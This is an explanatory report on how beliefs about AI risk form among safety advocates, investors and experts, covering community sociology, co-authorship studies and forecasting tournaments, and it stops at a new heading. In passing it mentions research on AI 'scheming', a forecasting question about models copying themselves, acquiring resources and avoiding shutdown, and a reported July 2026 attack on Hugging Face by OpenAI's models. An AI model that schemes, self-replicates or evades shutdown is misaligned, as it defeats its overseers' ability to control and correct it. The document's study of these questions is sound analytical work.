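We can learn more from a change of position than from a steady one, because we can compare its timing with changes in the person's interests and in the evidence. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from the group in mid-October and said he would not give again. By then voters were turning against the AI industry and Democrats were heading for a large victory. He may have reconsidered his views on regulation, or he may have wanted to keep his friends in the party. His later project to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats fits the second explanation slightly better.

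Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

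Anyone who assumed that Anthropic would act in its own interest would have predicted this change. The commitment put little money at risk while the models seemed far from dangerous, and more as they improved and the share sale approached. The company's argument that a pause would help its competitors can't explain the change by itself, because it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic first published the policy and already had powerful competitors.

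Anthropic could reply that the evidence had changed. In 2023 it could still hope that other companies would make equally strict commitments, or that governments would require them, but by 2026 it had reason to think neither would happen soon. An honest company might respond to such a change by dropping a promise that it had expected others to share.

Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down fits that explanation, but it also fits self-interest, because a leading company loses much less by slowing down with its rivals than by stopping alone.

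## Do expert communities produce the beliefs of their members?

A student might join an AI safety reading group for companionship and leave a year later convinced that AI may kill everyone, after other members told her which books to read and which objections were silly. Money can't explain her belief. A young founder who spends the same year among venture capitalists may become just as sure that the fear is nonsense. Good arguments may have persuaded either of them, or they may have adopted the opinion of the people around them.

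### How sociologists study experts

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. He thought they have the most influence when governments face an unfamiliar technical problem and don't yet know what they want. The term is not an insult, and one of his examples was the network of scientists who were right about the ozone layer.

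AI researchers have had this kind of influence for years. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that they had already contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared how particle physicists and molecular biologists work. The physicists worked in huge teams and spent much of their time studying the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked in small laboratories, and when an experiment failed they tended to vary the procedure and try again, often without finding out why it had failed. Both groups made discoveries. On her account, we should ask which mistakes AI safety researchers catch and which they miss because of how they work, since asking only whether they do real science is too simple.

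Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, interviewed people involved with the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Those who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement had gone into them, and had doubts. So did people who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers. The people with the least doubt were between these two groups. They relied on the missiles and trusted the organisations that built them, but had not produced the figures themselves. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of doubt against distance from the research dips in the middle.

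The trough was a sketch rather than a curve fitted to data, and it doesn't always hold. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later studied climate modellers, who according to the trough should have been full of doubt, and found some of them too attached to their own models.

If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, the firmest opinions should come from people one step away from the experiments, such as an investor whose fund depends on the technology or a campaigner who reads summaries of safety tests. Jensen Huang, who gives disaster a "0% chance", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of it, both fit this, since neither runs the experiments himself. But two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, and Yann LeCun doesn't fit the pattern. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also puts him at 0 per cent, and he has spent his career building neural networks.

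### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

The main sociological study of AI safety is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues who worked with her at Princeton. Ahmed had met effective altruists and their friends as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had seemed tightly clustered but not mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began putting large sums into their causes through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to study the effects. Her team started with the people and projects the fund supported and worked outward. The paper describes the community's practices but does not statistically test what causes its members' beliefs.

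The team concentrated on four "core sites". The summary of a talk at Princeton CITP lists them as online community-building (through career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, AI safety research and prize competitions. The team argues that these sites sustain one another. A career adviser might tell a computer science student that AI is the most important problem in the world. She then finds colleagues and reading material on the forums. Forecasts estimate when the danger will arrive, which makes a change of career feel urgent. Prizes draw in outsiders, who learn from them which problems the community considers important. Each recruit can go on to write posts and forecasts that bring in others.

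In Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed said the recruits came from a few disciplines, mostly computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophers and physicists. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Their research often appeared on web forums without peer review, and others built on it quickly because they thought time was short. If an early post contained a mistake, much later work could depend on it before anyone outside the community had checked it.

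She also told Hendrix that some computer science professors took the fund's grants without asking about the ideas behind the money. Other people told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. She said she had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She didn't say how often this happened, but where it did, outsiders could have mistaken several connected voices for independent ones.

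The prizes fit her account less well. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its staff's estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. A group that only wanted to hear its own opinions wouldn't offer that much money to be proved wrong. However, the fund chose the questions, and it collapsed with Bankman-Fried's exchange two months later.

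### What any young field looks like

Almost any new field would fit this description. In the 1940s the physicist Max Delbrück gathered a small circle to study viruses that infect bacteria. Several recruits were physicists who had read the same book, Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*. The circle trained newcomers at a summer course and shared results in an informal newsletter. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the early work in molecular biology, and one of its officials had named the field. Delbrück's circle helped found modern genetics, but historians often say it was slow to take in the 1944 evidence from Oswald Avery, an outsider, that genes are made of DNA.

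Ahmed's team chose not to examine other communities in depth, so the study can't show that AI safety is more closed than molecular biology was, or than AI ethics is now. The study itself came from a fairly small circle. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, alongside Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, and one of the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's work.

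People close to the safety movement make some of the same criticisms. Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article acknowledges that silos and gatekeeping are common among experts, and that academics also marry each other, but it describes AI safety as "especially walled off". Researchers and funders live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, and some researchers live with, date and talk online only to one another. Even people who work on alignment for a living must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work.

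David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish papers in the usual places. According to Transformer, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." They also said they were too busy and didn't know how to write such papers. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world reinvent existing methods, as we'd expect if they don't read or publish where everyone else does.

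Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. A small, overlapping group of researchers, who already expect powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers on scheming, so they could make the same mistake. The critics still take scheming seriously and want better experiments.

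The researchers' defence is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the leading companies is like three years elsewhere. If he is right about the pace, companies would often replace a model before ordinary peer review of research on it was finished. But a field can publish quickly and still pay outsiders to look for errors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which takes Ahmed's study as a warning about monoculture, proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose how they tested their own claims.

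Some safety work can already be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians into the field and lists mentors, fellowships and funders, much as Ahmed would predict. It also offers open problems and directs readers to a collection of proofs that a computer can verify. Such a proof is valid whether or not its author fears extinction, but it can't show that the mathematics describes real AI systems.

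### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far safety researchers are separated from those who study bias and other present harms. They used lists of typical terms and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the selected papers, linking those who had written a paper together.

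About 83 per cent of the links joined people from the same field. The separate figures for each field imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had picked partners at random, about half the links would have been between the two fields.

Some of this gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the terms in their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, are likely to get similar labels. The researchers tested whether the result was due to chance by shuffling the labels at random, but this removes the built-in similarity and makes the real network look more divided by comparison. Also, 51 per cent of the authors in the network counted as "mixed" because their work contained terms from both lists. This is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's statement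 that over four-fifths of collaborations were between authors "exclusively focused" on one field.

They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because 1 per cent of the authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths across the gap. But when they shuffled the labels, the top 1 per cent still lay on 53 per cent of the paths. Most co-author networks depend on a few very busy people. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent in the shuffled networks. The separation is real but smaller than their word "schism" suggests.

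We would need the same figures for neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and robotics, to know whether the gap is unusual. The study also covers only conference papers, but much safety research appears on forums and company websites. Even complete co-authorship data would not show what researchers believe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,550 papers and found that the two fields share many concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They did not study the communities themselves, because that would take anthropologists or sociologists.

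### How much the experts disagree

AI safety experts disagree about what human-level AI will look like and what its main dangers are, which would be surprising if their community simply gave them their beliefs. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a bigger and better version of the language models of the time, while four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted, at least partly, the familiar story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human control. The counts don't add up to 17 because not everyone discussed every topic.

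His interviewees also criticised their own movement for being too insular, relying too much on theory and not thinking independently enough. Some thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause.

McLean chose interviewees partly for the diversity of their opinions, so the amount of disagreement he found is weak evidence of how much there is in the movement as a whole. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, so the sample lacked the movement's most pessimistic wing. More importantly, everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews therefore show that members think for themselves about how AI might cause a disaster, but they can't show how members came to believe that it might.

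Surveys of AI experts in general get closer to that question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and asked which ideas from AI safety they knew. Many knew few of the basic concepts, and those who knew least were the least worried. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

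Safety advocates can read this survey as evidence that people worry once they understand the arguments, but experts who were already worried may have gone looking for the concepts. Similarly, people who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are more likely to believe in astrology, because few others bother to learn. The results would also look like this if experts who learned the concepts also gained friends and a career that encouraged them to worry. The survey does undermine the argument that most experts have weighed the case for catastrophe and rejected it, since many of the unworried hadn't encountered some of its basic ideas.

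### Investors, founders and laboratory staff

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the people who invest in AI and build it fast, and the related work offers less evidence. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares an accelerationist manifesto with documents from Yudkowsky's institute and from DAIR, but a manifesto can't show how its readers came to agree with it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) discusses venture capital and a business culture that treats technological disruption as inevitable and desirable, but it describes that culture better than it explains any one investor's opinion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) places LessWrong and Nous Research, a firm that calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company", in one network of related online communities.

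The best material on laboratory staff comes from Jasmine Sun, a journalist who goes to the industry's parties and conferences and interviews researchers off the record. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she asks them what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average marks. She said almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea, and most expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. Two months earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had called stories of AI job losses "all fake". Investors and laboratory staff may both want to build quickly, but they disagree about job losses.

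Sun found several motives for building AI anyway. Some researchers were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, and some thought nobody could stop it. Others wanted to secure their own future before everyone else sank into a "permanent underclass". A few influential people didn't much mind if machines took charge instead of humans. One told her his worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", where the monkeys were humans. She doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories.

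Sun also described how status can shape opinion. In her account, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, suggesting a timid person who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution, while founding a company that promises to automate all human labour is considered bold. She thinks the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work, although technical safety research suffers less because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. This looks like the pressure critics find in the safety community, but in the opposite direction.

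Company rules can also affect what staff tell each other and outsiders. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. A former researcher there said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, even outsiders who read everything the company publishes will get a more optimistic picture than its researchers have.

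Sun's interviews are useful but hard to check. She chose the interviewees, keeps them anonymous and doesn't say how many held each view. She was also speaking to a host whose listeners mostly worry about AI.

We have no basis for saying that either community does more to shape its members' beliefs, because nobody has studied the acceleration side in the way researchers have studied the safety side. Researchers have found forums, a shared reading list and a few dominant funders among safety advocates, who are easier to study because they argue at length on public websites, where a sociologist can read years of their disputes without asking permission. Investors do much of their talking in meetings and private group chats. An equivalent study of the acceleration side might examine those chats, along with start-up programmes, podcasts and pitch meetings.

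### Selection, persuasion and deference

A belief can be common in a group because people who already hold it are more likely to join. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 students at a college are worried about AI. Half of the worried students join a safety club, along with 2 per cent of the others. The club then has 44 members, and 25 of them (57 per cent) are worried, compared with 5 per cent of students across the college. Nobody has changed their mind, but someone who saw only the two percentages could conclude that the club makes students worry.

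Members can also persuade each other with good reasons. Ahmed herself described sceptics on the fringes of the community who became very concerned when ChatGPT came out. She suspects they fell for a marketing stunt. But they changed their minds after seeing what a machine could do, and if the community alone could have convinced them, it presumably would have done so earlier.

Members can also defer, adopting a belief because people they trust hold it. Everyone does this, and it usually works. Most of us believe that the liver filters blood because doctors say so. Deference goes wrong when the trusted people are deferring too, and nobody can tell how much evidence supports the belief.

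In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this could happen to people who reason perfectly, and called it an informational cascade. Suppose people announce one at a time whether they think AI is dangerous, and both answers seem equally likely at the start. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

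If the first two people both say "dangerous", the third should say it too, even if her own evidence points to "safe". Two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she should still think danger is 70 per cent likely. But the fourth person learns nothing from her verdict, because she would have given it whatever her evidence was. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was, so a hundred people may agree on the strength of two pieces of evidence. If people go with their own evidence whenever the two sides are evenly balanced, the whole group will settle on the wrong answer about 16 per cent of the time. If the hundred had pooled their evidence, most of it would have pointed to the wrong answer less than once in 10,000 times.

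Nobody in the example wants a particular answer, so the cascade is not motivated reasoning, and it could just as easily have settled on "safe". A small amount of strong public evidence can reverse a cascade. People can also avoid one by saying what they would have concluded alone. McLean asked his interviewees to do this, setting aside other people's opinions, but it's hard for anyone to know what they would think if they had never met their friends.

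| Explanation | When people come to hold the belief | What should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Before they join | Nothing about the group in particular |
| Persuasion by good reasons | After they hear the arguments, from anyone | The failure of a premise |
| Deference | After they learn what trusted members think | A trusted member's change of view, even without new reasons |

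All three explanations can be partly true of the same person. They all predict that people's views will match those of their peers, so finding such a match doesn't help researchers distinguish between them. Researchers would need to know what people believed before they joined the community.

Researchers could use the competition for places in AI safety to test whether joining the field changes people's beliefs. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so many applicants must only just miss a place. Researchers could ask every applicant for a private estimate of the danger from AI, then ask again a year later. The first answers would show how much the programme attracts and selects people who are already worried. If worry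 then rose more among those who narrowly got in than among those who narrowly missed out, the difference would be an effect of joining.

To separate persuasion from deference, researchers could give some applicants the community's best arguments without saying who made them, and tell others only what its leading figures believe. They could also discredit one of the community's arguments later, for instance by showing that an alarming experiment was faulty, and see whose beliefs changed. The same test would work on founders who apply to a start-up programme, if researchers asked them to estimate how much good AI will do.

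## Do advocates change their minds when evidence arrives?

Nobody has run those experiments on applicants, but people have been putting dates and probabilities on powerful AI for decades, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. A forecaster who mainly wants to be right should revise their forecast at least a little when evidence comes in. Some people have long suspected that these forecasts depend more on the forecaster's age than on evidence.

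### Just in time to live forever

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, that Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions that people would upload their minds into computers. By his account, she found that each predicted date matched the year in which the person who gave it would turn 70, so each of them expected the technology to arrive just in time to save them. Kelly turned this into the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, gives this history in *The Maes-Garreau Law* and reports that nobody kept the data.

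Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive around the time of their own deaths. They used 95 predictions from a search of the literature since 1950, which Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had commissioned. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of that date.

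AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, added a few predictions, and looked for the pattern differently. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* it is −0.017, practically zero.

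This is good evidence against only one kind of wishful thinking. Human-level AI wouldn't necessarily prevent anyone from dying, so forecasters may have had no reason to want it by a particular age. The law could still hold for predictions about uploading. AI Impacts suggests also checking whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner. Many safety advocates expect it soon and dread it, so that kind of wishful thinking can't fully explain early predictions.

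### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions tended to cluster 15 to 25 years ahead. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound important, and they can retire before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and concluded that the experts had no special insight.

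Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column for how each person had reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. As a result, Brooks, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

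Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the error, and Armstrong produced new figures. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Most groups' predictions still clustered, but the data no longer supported the claim that expertise made no difference. The test of the lifetime theory hadn't used the faulty column.

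In AI Impacts' version of the data, people who work on general AI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, with a median predicted date since 2000 of 2033, compared with 2051. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, but accepts that they may also know something the others don't. Perhaps people working on general AI also underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* finds that these explanations would produce graphs too similar to tell apart.

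Survey respondents predict later dates for advanced AI than similar people do in public statements, by roughly a decade. People with startling opinions are more likely to volunteer them, so published predictions will skew early even if every forecaster is honest.

### The 2022 tournament

Collections of old predictions mostly record what different people said at different times. To see whether people change their minds, researchers need to question the same people before and after they hear the other side.

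In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument would change people's minds. The 169 participants included experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered 172 questions and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

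By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
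|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. These results were probably closer to one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, than to four separate ones. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but it would count much the same surprise four times. A typical likelihood ratio for a single row is about 3, which is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better but not much evidence about extinction.

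The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and again the experts were further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and AI was a field that did progress rapidly. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

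In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whom to trust about the long term. It found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. So superforecasters can't settle the argument about extinction by citing their record in earlier contests, nor can worried experts by citing the mathematics medal. More questions will have answers in 2030, although one is about whether Nick Bostrom, whose book helped start the argument, will say that artificial general intelligence exists.

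### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The sceptic's and worrier's figures in the earlier example of honest disagreement came from this study. The institute ran it partly to test whether the superforecasters had failed to understand the case for worry. The blogger Scott Alexander raised the same doubt that July, after the institute published the tournament's results. He suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments before and had a dozen other questions to answer.

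The 11 sceptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the 11 concerned participants, the institute wanted people who would put the risk above 10 per cent. It asked staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, for recommendations and then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

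Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in AI safety, also paid for the study. It helped to choose one team, and its staff recommended reading for the other, the sceptics, including a series of essays by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. This would have been a good reason to doubt the result if the sceptics had been persuaded, but they weren't.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

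| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even after eight weeks, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other group.

The two medians moved by similar amounts relative to where they began. In odds, the concerned median fell by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25, while the sceptical median rose by about a fifth. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, by 5 compared with 0.02, but percentage points are misleading for such small numbers.

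The arguments caused only part of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they lowered them because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three halved an estimate of 60 per cent, partly for this reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

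### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the groups had failed to engage with or understand each other, and found little sign of this. In a survey at the end, each group could describe the other's main arguments much as that group itself did. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account left out the concerned group's leading argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Eighty hours is far more than most people spend on an opposing view, yet it closed very little of the gap between the groups.

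Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, they would agree more once they knew what had happened by 2030. Participants and staff proposed about 250 candidate cruxes, questions whose answers might change people's minds. The institute picked 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes and a few for longer study. For each crux, it asked how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

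One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group of testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside controlled settings. Two of the participants were a sceptic, whom the study calls Blake, and a member of the concerned group, whom it calls Yael.

| | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
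|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

If METR finds the abilities, Yael will become more worried and the two will disagree more. If it doesn't, Yael will become somewhat less worried and they will disagree less. Both think the second outcome is more likely, so on balance they should expect to disagree slightly less. By the study's measure, answering the question would remove about 5 per cent of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point.

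The share is so small partly for a mathematical reason. A person who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. Someone who is very confident must therefore expect to stay very confident. That confidence may be a mistake, but failing to anticipate a large change of mind isn't an additional one.

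The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent if METR found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1 per cent chance of that happening. The median concerned participant put the chance at 25 per cent. Sceptics generally wanted a real demonstration, whereas the concerned group gave more weight to theory. If most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed on a theoretical solution, the median concerned estimate would fall to 2 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

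Some events that people often argue about hardly mattered to either group. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test models before release. Participants within each group also disagreed about what explosive growth would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, ten participants would worry more, eight would worry less and four wouldn't change. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

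The groups' long-term expectations explained more of their disagreement. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected delays in robotics and in putting AI to use, and thought people would react to danger before it got out of hand.

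The sceptics put a 30 per cent chance on AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Several sceptics said they were worried about AI too, and one called a 1 per cent risk "a high risk". The sceptics' views are a poor guide to those of Jensen Huang or Marc Andreessen, so the study compares two groups of worried people more than it compares safety advocates with acceleration advocates.

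The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to make predictions in general. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and treated extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which could fail to happen. The concerned group pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and treated survival as the outcome that depended on such a chain. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

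### Waiting for friends to move

Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. The concerned group's median estimate would drop to 6 per cent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, which was the most informative question for that group.

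Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said they wouldn't change their views at all if those researchers became less worried. One said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group was a little more open to the other side, and would pay some attention if superforecasters became alarmed. Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would be expected to move the median pair of opponents about 10 per cent further apart.

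This could be the deference that makes informational cascades possible, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely saw a friend's change of mind as a sign that something important had happened. That is sensible as long as the friend is responding to evidence. If superforecasters wait for one another to become worried, and alignment researchers wait for one another to relax, both groups could unintentionally ignore a good deal of evidence.

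### Bias or different starting points?

Two honest people with different priors can study the same evidence and still disagree widely, so the lack of agreement doesn't show that either group was biased. The participants mostly exchanged arguments, and an argument that someone already knows shouldn't change their views much. But many sceptics were reading the detailed case for the first time, so it is more surprising that their views barely changed.

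One reader of the institute's summary thought the concerned group was more likely to be biased, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right about AI, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. The reader accepted that superforecasters could also be biased. They are known for trusting base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, and might not enjoy discovering a question on which base rates fail.

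The change in the concerned group's estimates counts somewhat against this charge. People who wanted the danger to be enormous would have looked for reasons to keep their estimates high, and they could have found plenty in a year of surprising AI progress. Instead, six of the 11 became less worried. However, three of those six did so because governments had begun to listen to people like them, which was also a flattering reason.

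Another reader suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments, because predicting a break with the past requires a theory of why it will happen, while people who expect things to go on as before can point to the past. A third proposed testing whether this was special pleading by finding out if the concerned group trusts long chains of reasoning on other subjects. If they reject such arguments about, say, economics or nuclear war and accept them only about AI, their attachment to the conclusion would be a plausible explanation.

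The participants' conditional forecasts offer a better test, because they record in advance how much each person expects a given finding to change their estimate. The median concerned participant said the risk would be about 23 per cent, rather than 25, if METR hadn't found the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. The institute could ask the same people again in 2031 and see whether their estimates had changed as they predicted. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was at least the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, though it isn't the same as an evaluator's finding that models can copy themselves, gather resources and escape shutdown. It would be useful to know whether any of the 11 sceptics has changed their mind since.

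If people don't change their minds in the way they said they would, that doesn't prove bias, because people are bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but some of them then lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about the question. Asked how likely a catastrophe by 2100 would be if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate disasters before 2030, they gave a median estimate of 37 per cent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour.

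The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common bias is in either camp. But it weakens the claim that the disagreement would end if people just read the other side's arguments.

### Forecasts since 2023

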